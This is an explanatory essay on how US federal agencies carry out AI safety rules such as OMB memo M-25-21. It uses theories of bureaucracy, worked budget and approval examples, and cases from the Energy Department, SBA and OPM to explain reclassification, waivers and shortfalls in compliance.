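# How agency self-interest shapes the implementation of AI safety rules

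## From a written rule to what an agency does

Most government rules on artificial intelligence take effect through an agency (a department, regulator or other public office) that has to turn the text into tests, lists, contracts and sometimes refusals. An agency's existing work, budget and habits can lead it to carry out a rule differently from how the rule's writers intended. Political scientists have studied this effect for decades, mostly in fields older than AI.

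In April 2025, the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) issued *Memo 25-21*, which told federal agencies to apply minimum safeguards, including testing before use and a route for appeals, to "high-impact" AI, roughly meaning AI that weighs heavily on decisions about people's rights or safety. When the deadline came in April 2026, the US Department of Energy posted a new list of its AI systems. *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*, an article on the government technology news site FedScoop, reports that two tools already in use at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, Copilot Studio and Copilot for Microsoft 365, had moved from high-impact to not high-impact, so the safeguards no longer applied to them. The department did not respond to FedScoop's request for comment. Moving a system out of a regulated category without changing the system is called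 reclassification. It can be proper, since an office assistant that drafts emails probably makes no decisions about people's rights, but it can also be the easiest way to meet a deadline.

### Testing, reporting and buying

A mandate is a duty that a law, an executive order or a central directive places on an agency. AI mandates mostly require an agency to test a system, report on it, or buy it only on certain terms.

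Testing tends to be the most laborious step. Under the OMB memo, an agency must test a high-impact system before deploying it, in a way that reflects real-world outcomes, and must write an impact assessment. Someone in the agency who had no part in developing the system must review the assessment. If the vendor keeps its code and data closed, the agency may query the service and study the outputs instead. This work takes skilled people, and it can produce results that the office waiting for the tool does not want.

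Reporting requires less of an agency and exposes more of what it does. Agencies report mainly through an AI use-case inventory, a list, usually public, of the AI systems an agency uses or plans to use. Most US agencies must publish one every year. The Department of Energy posts its inventory as a spreadsheet on its *DOE AI Use Case Inventory* web page.

Agencies pass purchasing rules on to vendors through contracts. In December 2025 OMB issued a memo on "unbiased AI principles", and in May 2026 the Department of Energy (2026) issued an acquisition letter applying it to the department's purchasing. The General Services Administration, which buys for much of the federal government, issued a long-awaited AI contract clause around the start of October 2026, as a deviation from the standard purchasing regulation. Will (2026) reported in *‘Hallelujah’* that some people who had commented on earlier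 drafts were relieved but still worried about how the clause would work in practice. Grants can also carry terms on AI, but they seldom do. *Between Niti and Nyaya* (2026), a paper on AI governance, cites a count in which nine of 407 AI-related federal funding opportunities contained explicit AI guardrails.

### Where the agency gets to choose

A written mandate goes through six steps before it has any effect: definition, assignment to an office, budget, guidance, individual decisions and enforcement. An agency has some choice at each step.

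A rule usually defines what it covers, but the agency must judge which of its systems meet the definition. In the OMB memo, AI is high-impact when its output serves as "a principal basis" for a decision with a legal or otherwise significant effect on rights or safety, so an agency has to decide what counts as "principal". The Small Business Administration (SBA), which backs loans to small firms, has a pilot program to detect fraud in pandemic assistance loans. Its inspector general, the agency's in-house watchdog, considers the pilot high-impact, but SBA managers told the watchdog that it did not qualify, according to FedScoop's *SBA gets another push to step up its AI game* (2026). OMB's list of presumed high-impact uses includes detecting fraud against government services, which weakens the managers' position, though they could argue that a fraud flag only starts an inquiry. The SBA had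 also left the pilot off its inventory, so outsiders would have had little chance to dispute the label without the watchdog.

Each agency head must name a Chief AI Officer, who may already hold another post. The officer promotes AI inside the agency, oversees compliance with the safeguards, and decides on waivers, which are recorded decisions to exempt a particular system from a safeguard. The officer therefore has a dual mandate, a duty both to promote an activity and to police it. The White House fairly openly favored promotion, recasting the officers as "change agents and AI advocates" in an April 2025 fact sheet quoted by MeriTalk, another government technology outlet. OMB also encouraged agencies to let the officials responsible for a tool's mission outcome accept its risks.

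A rule can fail at the budget stage without anybody deciding against it. The memo requires agencies to allocate "appropriate resources", and each agency decides what is appropriate. SBA managers told their inspector general that they had spent the past year improving IT infrastructure, cloud computing and network reliability. Meanwhile, the agency had neither convened its AI governance board nor finished its AI strategy. Will (2026) reported in *Keeping a human in the AI loop is 'untenable' due to cuts* that Rudolf Rojas, an IT program manager at the Agriculture Department, told a conference in October 2026 that the department no longer has the staff and contract support to keep a human in the loop, and called the practice "untenable".

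Guidance tells officials how to read a rule, and its writers can greatly change what the rule covers. In August 2026 the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), the government's human resources agency, advised departments that AI used to evaluate job applicants, or to review their files before an offer, is in most instances not high-impact. Yet federal employment decisions are on OMB's list of uses presumed to be high-impact. OPM reasoned that when an official independently reviews the data and logic before adopting the AI's work, that review justifies the decision and the AI's output is no longer a principal basis for it. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, an advocacy group, welcomed the clear instructions but objected to this part. He argued in FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring* (2026) that a tool that summarises candidates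 and recommends some of them will strongly influence who gets the job, and that agencies could now use it without the safeguards. OPM's chief information officer, Adam Starr, was instead concerned that "overly cautious" agencies had been treating any AI in hiring as high-impact.

Agencies decide how the rules apply one system at a time, and outsiders see this stage least. The Department of Energy's *Artificial Intelligence Compliance Plan* (2025) describes a typical arrangement. A working group supplies a checklist, offices report their own systems, and the department works with each system's owner to determine whether it is high-impact. If the owner cannot apply the safeguards, the Chief AI Officer chooses between a waiver and termination. A waiver is more burdensome than a finding that a system is not high-impact, because the officer must write a risk assessment specific to the system,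 report to OMB within 30 days and recertify every year. For a system on the list of those presumed to be high-impact, a finding that it is not requires a written explanation and a published summary, but no yearly renewal. An agency that wants to use a tool without the safeguards therefore has a reason to argue first that the tool is not high-impact. FedScoop found that most inventories do not mention waivers, which is consistent with this reasoning but also with agencies having met the requirements.

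Each agency is first responsible for enforcing the rules on its own AI, and it must stop using any high-impact tool that doesn't meet them. When journalists found inconsistencies in the 2023 AI inventories, an OMB spokesperson told FedScoop that agencies "are responsible for maintaining the accuracy" of their inventories. Outside pressure comes from inspectors general, the Government Accountability Office (Congress's auditor), congressional committees and the press. The SBA faced pressure from most of these within a few months in 2026, after posting its first inventory two months late.

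The steps between a written rule and what an agency does can fail together. *Between Niti and Nyaya* points out that a person who wants to contest a benefits decision may depend at once on a governor's office, an advisory council, a legislative committee and an agency's budget.

### Principals, agents and drift

Political scientists describe this chain in terms borrowed from economics, with a principal who gives an order and an agent who must carry it out. Magazinnik's *Introduction to the American Political Process* explains that the principal cannot perfectly monitor the agent because watching is infeasible or expensive. Congress and the president are principals and a department is their agent, but the department is also a principal to the offices below it. The Energy Department's headquarters, for example, answers to OMB for labels but learns about them largely from its own laboratories.

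Agency drift is the gap between what a mandate's drafters agreed and what the agency does with it. Coalitional drift happens when a rule's effect changes because new elected leaders want something different. Both can leave a rule weaker than intended, but in coalitional drift the agency may be obeying perfectly. Legislators have reason to fear both. McCubbins, Noll and colleagues (1989) described an agency's structure and procedures as an advance agreement that limits what legislators and the president can each do later to bend the agency their own way. McCubbins, Noll and Weingast (2005), in *The Political Economy of Law*, extended the idea to procedures that shape the decisions of courts and future elected officials.

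The Biden administration's 2024 memo on federal AI had separate categories for "rights-impacting" and "safety-impacting" AI, according to the Federation of American Scientists, a policy research group. The Trump administration rescinded it and issued a new memo with the single high-impact label, but Anex-Ries told FedScoop that the new memo kept a significant number of the old safeguards. Procedures can protect against new leaders, but Peterson (2026), in *AI Governance under Political Turnover*, argues with a formal model that stable, well-documented AI review can also teach a later government exactly which actions will pass.

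An agency's mission is the task its staff see as their real work. Its autonomy is its freedom to act without interference from rivals or overseers, and its turf is the area of work it claims to be in charge of. Its capacity is the staff, skills, money and data it has for a task. Self-interest, as used here, need not involve greed or bad faith. Staff who believe their job is to get loans to small firms quickly may sincerely see an impact assessment as an obstacle to the public good.

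An agency's self-interest affects how it applies a rule differently depending on whom it polices. The memo from the Executive Office of the President covers AI that agencies use themselves, not how they regulate other people's AI. An agency that polices companies can gain authority from a broad rule, and a company that thinks the agency has been too strict will usually complain. The agency may also be lenient with firms whose information or goodwill it needs. An agency that polices itself must use its own programs' resources for each safeguard and holds nearly all the evidence, so it has an interest in reading the rule narrowly. An agency that buys AI is in both positions, because it polices the vendor while wanting the vendor's product.

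### Four explanations for a shortfall

Agencies often fall short of what written rules require. *Between Niti and Nyaya* cites a review that could confirm from public records the implementation of fewer than 40 percent of 45 federal AI requirements. Some agencies may have complied without publishing the proof. If the gap is mostly real, it could come from self-interest, a lack of capacity, orders from higher-level leaders, or wording so unclear that honest officials read it differently, and each of these causes leaves different evidence.

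| Explanation | Where the shortfall should appear | What should shrink it |
|---|---|---|
| Self-interest | Where the rule hampers the mission, costs autonomy or exposes the agency; compliance stays good where it is cheap | An outside check or a penalty; money alone does little |
| Lack of capacity | Wherever the work needs scarce skills or time, including work the agency wants done | Money, staff and training |
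| Orders from above | In many agencies at once, soon after new leaders or a new directive | A new order or new leaders |
| Unclear wording | Where the text is ambiguous, with errors towards strictness as well as laxity | A clearer text or an authoritative reading |

The most useful comparison is usually within a single agency, where the leaders, staff and budget are the same. If an agency files its reports on time and tests its minor tools but finds a reason to exempt the one tool its mission depends on, lack of capacity is a poor explanation. If it also fails at easy, harmless duties, self-interest becomes less plausible. The early federal inventories look more like the second pattern. Lawrence, Cui and Ho, whose review is summarised in *One Bad NOFO?* (2025), found that nearly half of agencies left out machine-learning uses already known to exist, and their analysis pointed to inadequate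 training and tight resources. Listing a known system takes few resources. Some agencies may have left systems out to avoid embarrassment, but disorganisation seems a likelier reason for so many agencies to omit systems that outsiders already knew about.

When an agency's funding changes, it helps to compare its compliance before and after. If a shortfall persists after funds and staff arrive, lack of capacity was at most part of the explanation. The Agriculture Department would be a fair test if its staffing recovers, because we could see whether it puts people back in the loop. Rojas does not sound like an official looking for an excuse, since he wants AI agents to have minimal privileges and called for more regulation of the technology than he thinks the administration favours.

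An agency partly chooses its own capacity, which complicates the comparison. In the year its governance board never met, the SBA had money for technology and spent it on networks and cloud services. That may have been a sensible order of work, as its managers suggested, or it may show how little the agency valued the rule. A lack of funds explains the board's failure to meet less well than it would explain missing tests, because convening a board takes only a few meetings.

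Orders from above can also match what an agency already wants. OPM's hiring memo was close to an instruction for the departments that received it, so those that drop the safeguards after reading it are not doing so on their own initiative. But OPM runs federal hiring platforms such as USAJOBS and USA Staffing and is adding features to them, so it has its own stake in how freely departments use AI to hire, apart from anything the White House wants.

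Unclear wording and self-interest are the hardest two causes to tell apart, because an ambiguous phrase lets a self-interested official choose how to read it. FedScoop noted that the roughly 40 agencies in OMB's 2025 publication disclosed substantially different numbers of high-impact uses, but this does not settle the question, because agencies do different work and a fair comparison needs similar tools at different agencies. The direction of the errors is better evidence. Under "a principal basis", several agencies have concluded that a tool is not high-impact if it does not itself make the decision, which suits them. Others, by Starr's account, treated all hiring AI as high-impact, which brought them extra work. That agencies erred in both directions suggests that the wording is the cause.

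Even over-compliance can be read as self-interested, because an official who applies every safeguard is hard to blame when something goes wrong. If analysts can attribute both strictness and laxity to self-interest after the fact, the explanation is empty. They therefore have to identify the agency's interest beforehand, from its mission, its past disputes over jurisdiction and the burden the rule would place on it, and only then look at whether it applied the rule strictly or loosely.

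## What theories of bureaucracy predict

Predicting an agency's interest requires a theory of what its officials want. Economists have mostly proposed money. Political scientists have added interesting work, a sense of mission, victories over rival offices and a good reputation, and some explain shortfalls in implementation without assuming anyone wants the rule to fail. All of these theories are older than AI rules, so their implications for AI testing are inferred. "The agency wants" is shorthand throughout for what its leading officials want.

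### Budgets

The best-known economic theory of bureaucracy holds that senior officials try to make their agency's budget as large as they can. Niskanen (1968), in *The Peculiar Economics of Bureaucracy*, reasoned that they do so because salary, perquisites, reputation, power and ease of management all rise with the total budget. He expanded the argument in *Bureaucracy and Representative Government* (1971). Officials can succeed because the agency provides its whole output to the legislature for a lump sum rather than at a price per unit, and because it knows its own costs far better than the legislature does. According to Friedman's *Why Bureaucrats don't Maximize their Budgets*, the agency finds the largest output it can produce for slightly less than the legislature thinks it is worth, then exaggerates the cost of anything smaller.

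Suppose an office tests Q AI systems a year. The legislature would pay at most B = 100Q − Q² for the tests, and the office must spend at least C = 20Q + Q², both in thousands of dollars. Each extra test is worth a little less than the last (100 − 2Q) and costs a little more (20 + 2Q). These amounts are equal at Q = 20, the efficient output, where the tests are worth $1.6 million to the legislature and cost $800,000, a gain of $800,000.

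An office that maximises its budget adds tests until the budget just covers the cost. Setting 100Q − Q² equal to 20Q + Q² gives 80Q = 2Q², so Q = 40 and B = C = 2,400. The office now runs twice as many tests at three times the cost, and the legislature gains nothing. The last test costs about 100 and is worth about 20. An auditor would find no waste in the ordinary sense, because 40 tests do cost 2,400.

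An office with lower costs ends up with more money than its work requires. If every test cost 20, the office would stop at 50 tests, where one more would be worth nothing to the legislature. It would collect 2,500 for work that costs 1,000. Niskanen called this kind of surplus "fat".

The predicted response to an AI safety rule depends on whether the rule brings the office money. An office that runs tests should propose more of them than are worth running, bundle them so that nobody can price a single test, and favour absorbing rival testers. A lending office should resist the same tests. Let Q now stand for loans, and suppose a safeguard adds 10 to the cost of each loan without changing what the legislature will pay. With the original cost curve, the office can afford 35 loans instead of 40, and its budget falls from 2,400 to 2,275. The low-cost office would not mind, because its budget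 would stay at 2,500 even though its costs would rise from 1,000 to 1,500.

Miller and Moe (1983), in *Bureaucrats, Legislators, and the Size of Government*, objected to the idea that officials can impose their preferred package on a legislature. They worked through possible bargains between the two sides and found that budget-maximising officials do not necessarily produce too much. The outcome depends mainly on how the legislature oversees the agency and organises itself. In the testing example, a legislature that could get honest quotes for 10, 20, 30 and 40 tests would buy 20 and keep the whole gain of 800.

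Niskanen accepted much of this. According to Weimer's *The Synergy of Practice and Theory* (2013), Niskanen had changed the model by 1975 so that officials valued spare money, the gap between the budget and the minimum cost of the work. Officials cannot take that money home, so they spend it on extra staff or easier management, and they have a reason to hide it. In *A Reassessment* (1996), Niskanen judged his original theory incomplete and in significant part wrong, and dropped the assumption that officials maximise the total budget. He kept the claim that legislators monitor agencies too little, because each legislator receives only a small share of the benefit from an efficient agency.

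The revision changes the prediction for well-funded agencies. The low-cost lending office did not mind the safeguard when it cared only about its total budget. Under the revision it would have a reason to resist, because the safeguard would cut its spare money by a third, from 1,500 to 1,000. If well-funded agencies resist cheap safeguards, that fits the revised theory but not the original.

### Evidence on budget-seeking

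Officials do not seem to earn much more when their agencies grow. Johnson and Libecap tested this in *Explaining the Success of Federal Employees as an Interest Group* (1994), using data on 15,000 white-collar federal employees in 45 agencies in 1980 and 1985. Agency growth raised pay by a statistically significant amount in only one of many tests, and even there doubling an agency's size raised salaries by only 4.4 percent. The effect was no longer significant when they left out the Department of Defense. They had argued in *Agency Growth, Salaries and the Protected Bureaucrat* (1989) that civil service rules shield most federal employees from changes in staffing and budgets.

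The budget theory may fit armed forces better than civilian agencies, which could explain the result for Defense. Niskanen later suspected that his long experience as a defence analyst had distorted his view, because military officers can win promotion only inside their own service and so have more reason than civilian officials to want it to grow.

Many senior officials do not want bigger budgets. The political scientist Julie Dolan surveyed federal senior executives and the public in 1996 and 1997. According to Government Executive (2002), the executives wanted more spending than the public on only two of 15 programmes, the environment and foreign aid. Forty-seven percent of the public wanted more Social Security spending, compared with fewer than 10 percent of the executives. Health department officials were also more frugal than the public on health care, child care and AIDS research,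 all of which their department handled. Dolan allowed that this may be because executives know more about current spending and political limits.

State agency heads also vary in how much growth they want. Bowling, Cho and Wright (2004), in *Establishing a continuum from minimizing to maximizing bureaucrats*, used eight surveys of state agency heads from 1964 to 1998 and found that a substantial proportion wanted no expansion of their own programmes or of the state budget. Arapis and Bowling (2020), in *From Maximizing to Minimizing*, found a notable number of such officials among roughly 9,500 responses from 1974 to 2008. Governors, client groups, budget rules and the state of public finances influenced the responses. Both studies rely on stated preferences, and an agency head who wants no growth may still request it.

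Evidence on actual spending supports the theory better. Kiewiet's *Bureaucrats and Budgetary Outcomes* (1991) cites an estimate by Thomas Borcherding that rising public demand accounts for only about half of the growth of the public sector. Officials could be responsible for some of the rest, but so could legislators and interest groups. Niskanen thought the best evidence came from Thomas Romer and Howard Rosenthal's studies of school districts in Oregon and New York. Spending per pupil was about 15 percent higher in districts where the fallback budget, the amount a district received if no new budget passed, was too small to keep the schools running than in districts where it was sufficient. People will accept an expensive proposal if the alternative is a closed school, and a legislature might likewise accept an overpriced testing programme if the alternative is no testing.

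*The Budget-Maximizing Bureaucrat* (1991), a volume edited by Blais and Dion, appraises the theory and covers spending outcomes, officials' votes and policy attitudes, public sector unions and European bureaucracies. Weimer cites it for the first two decades of tests and calls the record mixed. He adds that a fair test requires assumptions about how closely the legislature was watching, so a failed prediction can mean that officials did not seek money or that somebody stopped them. Niskanen admitted that he did not know how to frame a testable hypothesis to separate officials' share of the waste from politicians'.

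On this evidence, it is a poor default to assume that a civilian agency facing an AI rule wants a bigger budget, though it is reasonable to suspect this of an office that sells testing to a legislature with no other supplier.

### Interesting work, mission and reputation

Patrick Dunleavy, a British political scientist, agreed with Niskanen that officials are self-interested but disagreed about what they want. In his bureau-shaping model, which he set out at length in *Democracy, Bureaucracy and Public Choice* (1991), an individual official gains little by fighting for a larger budget, because everyone in the office shares the benefit and much of a department's money passes through to contractors, claimants or other public bodies. Senior officials would rather have varied, influential work close to political leaders, in a small office with few operational risks. They can get it by handing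 routine work to contractors or separate agencies, even if they lose the budget for that work.

Under an AI safety rule, a bureau-shaping official would keep the strategy work and the seat on the governance board, and pass the testing to a vendor or a junior office. This could work well if the testing goes to specialists, but it could also separate the people who understand the test results from the person who decides whether to deploy the system.

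Britain's Next Steps reform, which from 1988 moved much of the civil service's delivery work into separate executive agencies, is the standard example. Critics point out that ministers wanted the reform, so it may reveal little about what officials prefer. Defenders can answer that budget-maximising officials would have fought to keep the staff and money, whereas senior officials let much of both go. A harder problem is that the model fits many different outcomes. According to *The bureaucracy as an interest group*, the model allows for top officials who oversupply, as in defence, and for others who create queues or overcut budgets, as in welfare. To test the model, an analyst has to derive its prediction from an agency's structure and funding.

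James Q. Wilson put less weight on what individual officials gain. In *Bureaucracy* (1989), he argued that each agency builds its culture around its critical tasks. According to the summary of the book in The Regulatory Review's *Bureaucratic Breakdown* (2012), front-line staff define that culture through their daily work, while executives guard turf, autonomy and resources. A task outside the core mission gets less energy and weaker staff, and the people who work on it are promoted more slowly, even if nobody objects to the task. The State Department long ranked embassy security low because diplomats saw their job as meeting foreigners and reporting on them, and security got in the way.

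Executives may also turn down new work that threatens their autonomy, which a budget-maximiser would not do. J. Edgar Hoover kept the FBI out of drug enforcement for decades, partly because he feared that drug money would corrupt his agents. Wilson's theory therefore predicts that an agency will avoid a duty to test AI if it would have to share control with rivals or take the blame for failures it cannot prevent. It also predicts that an agency will grant exemptions mainly to the tools its staff rely on most.

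Managers can see whether an office has completed an AI impact assessment, but they can seldom see whether the assessment prevented any harm. Wilson called an agency "procedural" when its managers can observe its activities but not its results, and he expected those managers to supervise the procedure. On this account, an agency might complete all the required safety paperwork while learning little about its AI systems.

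Critics often complain that mission and culture are vague enough to explain anything, since an agency's mission can be inferred from the same behavior it is supposed to explain. Researchers can avoid this circular reasoning by using evidence from before the rule, such as whom the agency promotes and what its recruits learn to do. The theory also has to allow for change, because a scandal, a new profession among the staff or a long-serving leader can make a neglected task central. Wilson's account is better at explaining why this change is slow than at predicting when it will happen.

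In *The Forging of Bureaucratic Autonomy* (2001) and *Reputation and Power* (2010), a study of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), Daniel Carpenter argued that agencies act to protect their reputations with audiences that include legislators, professions, companies and the press. A good reputation is useful because an agency known for competence can start new programmes without waiting for explicit approval from the legislature.

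The FDA's history shows how this leads to strictness. In the early 1960s its reviewer Frances Kelsey withheld approval of thalidomide, a sedative that caused severe birth defects in Europe, and the agency's standing rose. After that, approving a harmful drug would have damaged its standing far more than delaying a good one, because the patients who might have benefited from the delayed drug would seldom know. An agency that tests AI models for public release might behave similarly. An agency that uses AI itself would probably take more care over a public chatbot, whose mistakes newspapers report, than over a system that ranks applicants out of public view.

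Concern for reputation can also make a regulator lenient. Cicero Institute's *Squawking & Capture* discusses a model by the economist Clare Leaver in which an evaluator, perhaps a politician or a manager, judges a regulator. The regulated firm complains, or "squawks", when a decision goes against it and stays quiet when a decision is too generous, so a regulator who wants to look competent may give way to keep the firm quiet. Since reputation can lead to either strictness or leniency, the theory gives a definite prediction only once we know who is watching, which mistakes they can see and who is able to complain. For a frontier model (one of the most capable general-purpose models of its time), the developer can complain at once about a slow test, while the victims of a missed hazard may not appear for years. This points to leniency unless Congress or the press is paying close attention.

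### Bargaining over the rule

A large department rarely has one set of goals, though this section has so far treated "the agency" as if it did. In a 1972 article, Graham Allison, known for his study of the Cuban missile crisis, and Morton Halperin, a former Pentagon official, described policy as the result of bargaining among officials in different posts. An official's post affects what they notice and what powers they have. One official drafts an order, another funds it and a third signs it. The outcome may be a compromise that none of them proposed. Bargaining continues after the decision because officials who opposed it may have to carry it out.

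In a hypothetical department that wants an AI tool to screen job applicants, the personnel office wants it soon, the privacy lawyers want it tested, the technology office worries about security, and the contracting office wants to sign before the financial year ends. They may settle on a "pilot" with a promise to test later. On this theory, the safeguards depend heavily on who has to sign. The department will probably test the tool if the testers must approve it before any money is spent, but probably won't if they only receive a copy of the contract afterwards.

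In a 1992 re-examination of Allison's models, Jonathan Bendor and Thomas Hammond objected that he had neglected hierarchy. A president or department head is more than another player, because they can appoint, dismiss and overrule the rest. Bendor and Hammond also thought the bargaining model had too many ingredients to yield firm predictions. The best reply to the objection about hierarchy is that leaders have little time. Few AI tools will reach a department head, so lower officials can bargain over most of them undisturbed. Where a leader does take an interest, the theory should predict less bargaining.

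McCubbins, Noll and Weingast argued in 1989 that disagreements among elected leaders determine how far an agency can stray before anyone corrects it. In a simple example, the House wants developers to test a model for 30 days before release, the Senate wants 60 and the president wants 20. They compromise on a law that requires 45 days, but the agency that enforces it would prefer 0.

The example rests on these assumptions:

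- Each party cares only about the number of days and prefers a number closer to its own.
- Everyone knows what the others want.
- Only a new law can correct the agency, so courts, budget cuts and dismissals play no part.
- Congress cannot gather the two-thirds majorities that would override a veto.
- The president got something else in return for signing. On testing alone, a president who wants 20 days would rather have no rule, which is 20 days away, than a 45-day rule, which is 25 days away.

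The agency can settle on 20 days, which is exactly what the president wants. Both chambers would prefer a longer test, but the president would block any increase. If the agency set 10 days instead, the president would also prefer a longer test and would sign any new law that set more than 10 days and fewer than 30. So the agency stops at 20, and agency drift alone removes 25 of the 45 days, although no elected leader has changed their mind.

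The result depends on the assumptions. If the two chambers could override the veto, and one still wanted 30 days and the other 60, the agency could not go below 30. If a new president wanted 5 days, the agency could go down to 5, and the extra 15 days of loss would be coalitional drift.

The assumption about courts is the weakest. An agency that accepted 20 days when a statute plainly requires 45 would probably lose in court if someone with standing sued. The argument is stronger where the law asks for "adequate" testing or where outsiders cannot see what the agency accepted. The example does not fit OMB's memo on federal AI well, because the White House can rewrite the memo without Congress. An agency can drift from a president's directive only when the White House does not notice, does not mind or has more urgent things to do.

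### Shortfalls that nobody intends

Jeffrey Pressman and Aaron Wildavsky's *Implementation* (1973) is the classic account of a programme that failed without opposition. In 1966 the federal Economic Development Administration committed about $23 million to public works and business loans in Oakland, California, to create jobs for unemployed residents. Three years later it had spent about $3 million and created few jobs. According to *The EDA in Oakland*, a retrospective on the book, Pressman and Wildavsky found that the causes were "of a prosaic and everyday character". Many participants had to give their approval and then keep to what they had agreed.

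Pressman and Wildavsky's *Implementation* counted 70 separate agreements needed to carry out a federal jobs programme in Oakland. If each agreement has a 95 percent chance of success, and the chances are independent, the probability that all 70 succeed is 0.95⁷⁰, or about 3 percent. The probability of success falls below half by the fourteenth agreement. Even if each agreement has a 99 percent chance, the probability that all 70 succeed is only about half.

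AI safeguards need fewer agreements than a port project, but each added agreement still lowers the chance of success. Suppose that testing a tool takes 20 agreements, among the program office, the vendor, the independent reviewer and others, and that declaring the tool exempt takes three. If each agreement has a 95 percent chance of being reached, testing is approved about 36 percent of the time and an exemption about 86 percent. Exemptions would accumulate even if every official preferred testing, because they need fewer agreements. An analyst who sees many exemptions and infers self-interest could therefore be wrong.

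Critics of the calculation have pointed out that officials do not give up after one refusal. If they can ask a second time at the same odds, each agreement succeeds 99.75 percent of the time and all 70 succeed about 84 percent of the time. Combining the 70 approvals into 10 packages, each with a 95 percent chance, raises the odds to about 60 percent. One agreement can also make the next more likely, as when others sign because a department head has. These points show that 3 percent is too low a forecast, but the delay remains. Seventy approvals in sequence at two weeks each take 140 weeks, and a test result that arrives after nearly three years may describe a model that its developer has already replaced.

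Low capacity may weaken compliance as well as slow an agency's work. Huber and McCarty's *Bureaucratic capacity, delegation, and political reform* (2004) sets out a formal model in which officials of low ability have less incentive to obey because they cannot control the results of their own efforts. To be safe, they have to aim well past the legal minimum, and at some point the extra effort is no longer worth it.

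Suppose a rule requires 45 days of testing, the agency would rather do none, and the penalty for falling short is as bad for the agency as 50 days of testing. A capable agency schedules 45 days and meets the rule. A less capable agency may miss its schedule by up to 15 days in either direction, with every result in that range equally likely. If it schedules 45 days, it fails half the time. To be sure of complying it must schedule 60, which is worse for it than the penalty. Any shorter schedule is also worse than doing no testing, so it does none and accepts the penalty. A penalty equivalent to more than 60 days of testing would lead it to schedule 60 days. Training that cut its errors to less than five days would also lead it to comply, because it could then be sure of meeting the rule with a schedule of under 50 days.

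In the Huber and McCarty model, lack of capacity and self-interest are hard to tell apart, because an agency's capacity affects whether compliance is in its interest. If an agency starts to comply after it hires skilled testers, the new staff may have given it a reason to, though the more obvious explanation is that it was willing all along and lacked the means.

Their model concerns whole political systems with weak bureaucracies, so applying it to Washington or Brussels requires some caution. It can still be relevant there, because the argument requires only that an agency be weak at the task in question, and an agency can be very good at paying pensions and very bad at testing a language model. In the model, politicians facing a weak bureaucracy can also end up in a trap that gives them little reason to improve it. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Competent Bureaucracy* (2026)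 argues that laws which agencies cannot administer become "merely expressions of intent".

### Predictions and counter-evidence

Nearly all of these theories predict that agencies will sometimes fall short of a safety rule, so a shortfall alone cannot show which theory is right. Evidence that contradicts one of the theories is more useful.

| Theory | Predicted behaviour under an AI safety rule | Observation that would count against it |
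|---|---|---|
| Budget-maximising (Niskanen, original) | Agencies seek large, bundled testing programmes and resist safeguards that add cost without money | Agencies refuse testing work that comes with generous funding |
| Spare money (Niskanen, revised) | Agencies resist safeguards that use up slack, even when their total budget is safe | Agencies with ample slack adopt unfunded safeguards without pressure |
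| Bureau-shaping (Dunleavy) | Senior officials keep AI strategy and hand routine testing to contractors or junior offices | Senior officials fight to keep routine testing in their own offices |
| Mission and autonomy (Wilson) | Agencies neglect safeguards that slow the core task and avoid sharing control with rivals | Without outside pressure, an agency tests its most important tools as thoroughly as its minor ones |
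| Bargaining among offices (Allison and Halperin) | Safeguards change with the list of offices that must sign | Adding or removing a safety office's signature makes no difference |
| Reputation (Carpenter) | Agencies are strict where an important audience can see failures and lax where none can | Agencies take equal care over visible and hidden systems |
| Drift between vetoes (McCubbins, Noll and Weingast) | An agency moves towards its own preference until all the leaders needed for a new law would agree to correct it | An agency keeps to the agreed terms although a veto would protect a departure and no court would intervene |
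| Joint action (Pressman and Wildavsky) | Delay and failure rise with the number of approvals, even for tools and tests that everybody wants | Tasks that one office can finish alone fail as often as tasks that need many approvals |
| Low capacity (Huber and McCarty) | Less skilled agencies make less effort to comply under the same penalty | Skilled and unskilled agencies with similar aims try equally hard, and only their results differ |

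## The US federal rule on high-impact AI

Nearly every US federal agency that uses AI is subject to the same rule on high-impact systems, and all had until 3 April 2026 to comply. If two agencies treat similar tools differently, differences in the rule's text cannot be the reason, so the rule is a fair test of theories of bureaucracy. Intelligence agencies and national security systems are exempt from the safeguards, and the Pentagon does not have to publish an AI inventory.

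### Three versions of the rule

The rule began with Executive Order 13960, which President Trump signed in December 2020. The order required agencies to disclose their AI uses and set out nine principles for government AI, including lawfulness, accuracy, security and accountability. Lawrence, Cui and Ho (2023), in *The Bureaucratic Challenge to AI Governance*, count it among the pillars of federal AI strategy. Congress made the inventory of AI uses a statutory duty in the defence authorisation act for 2023, so a president can no longer end it by rescinding an order. The specific safeguards have weaker protection, because OMB put them in memos that a later OMB can replace.

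OMB, then under President Biden, issued the safeguards in March 2024 in memo M-24-10. The memo also set a date by which agencies had to stop using tools that did not meet them. Just over a year later, the Trump administration replaced it with M-25-21, OMB's *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), which merged the older memo's rights-impacting and safety-impacting categories into one.

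Langevin (2026) compared the two memos in *Who Governs Government AI?* and found that the new one kept the requirements for testing, impact assessments, training and human oversight. It no longer requires agencies to notify the public in plain language or let people opt out. The independent evaluation, previously done by the Chief AI Officer or an advisory board, can now be done by any uninvolved reviewer inside the agency. The impact assessment must now also cover costs and expected benefits, and an official must sign to accept the risk. Because so much carried over, agencies had about two years to prepare for the deadline, although some of the staff who began the work under Biden had probably left.

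### The safeguards and the duty to stop

M-25-21 counts AI as high-impact when its output is a principal basis for decisions with a "legal, material, binding, or significant effect" on people's rights or privacy, their access to things like housing, credit, jobs or government services, health and safety, critical infrastructure, or strategic assets such as classified information. For each high-impact use, an agency must:

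- test the system before deployment and plan how to reduce the risks;
- complete an impact assessment;
- monitor the system in use, with periodic human review "where feasible";
- train its operators, as often as the agency thinks right;
- keep suitable human oversight, with a fail-safe "when practicable";
- give the people affected a timely human review and a chance to appeal, "when appropriate";
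- let users and the public send feedback, "where appropriate".

The requirements for testing and impact assessment have no such qualifiers, so an agency has the most leeway over the safeguards that protect people after a tool is in use.

Agencies report on these duties through a form in OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025). The form has nine fields on risk management for a deployed high-impact tool. Seven are multiple-choice questions, such as whether the agency has tested the tool, and only one requires a written answer, which describes the tool's potential impacts. Outsiders can therefore learn from a complete entry that an official answered the questions, but little about how hard the tests were. One would expect this from Wilson's account of procedural agencies.

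Agencies had to "safely discontinue" any high-impact tool that did not meet the minimum practices by the deadline. The memo names no other penalty. OMB can ask for evidence, but it does not approve each tool.

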